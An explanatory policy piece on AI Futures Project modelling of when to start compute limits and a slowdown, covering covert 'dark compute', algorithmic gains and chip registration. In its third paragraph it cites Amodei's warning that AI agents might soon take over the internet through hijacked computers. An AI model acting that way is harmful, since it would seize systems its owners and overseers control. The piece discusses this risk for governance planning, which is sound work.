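The AI Futures Project modelled the effect of starting its compute-allocation rule at different dates. Starting earlier mostly delays the automation of programming and adds less time to the more dangerous period that follows. An early start is therefore most valuable if AI is already dangerous before it automates programming. In August, some of the team thought that imposing strict limits immediately would be clearly beneficial, while others expected little or no benefit. They all supported starting with a moderate slowdown so that regulators could learn how to run a strict one.

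Waiting also makes compute controls harder to impose and enforce. If the stock of chips doubles every year and inspectors always miss the same share of it, the number of hidden chips doubles as well. With algorithms improving three- to sixfold a year, each year's delay would give a covert project 6 to 12 times as much effective compute when an agreement began. Developers would also release more open-weight models in the meantime. An early, mild rule would set a precedent for stricter ones, and a government that planned to act later might change its mind.

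By the autumn of 2026, the argument for waiting was much weaker. Amodei now considers current models an "almost endless gold mine" for safety research. In September he warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a slowdown that waits for Plan A's monitoring equipment would begin too late.

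Governments can prepare for a slowdown without deciding when to start it. The AI Futures Project recommends acting now to prevent the build-up of "dark compute", meaning chips outside any future agreement. Registering chips as factories produce them would help whether AI research is automated in 2027 or 2037, and it costs little if the danger is distant. A strict cap on research compute is far more expensive, so the case for imposing one now depends much more on how likely short timelines are.
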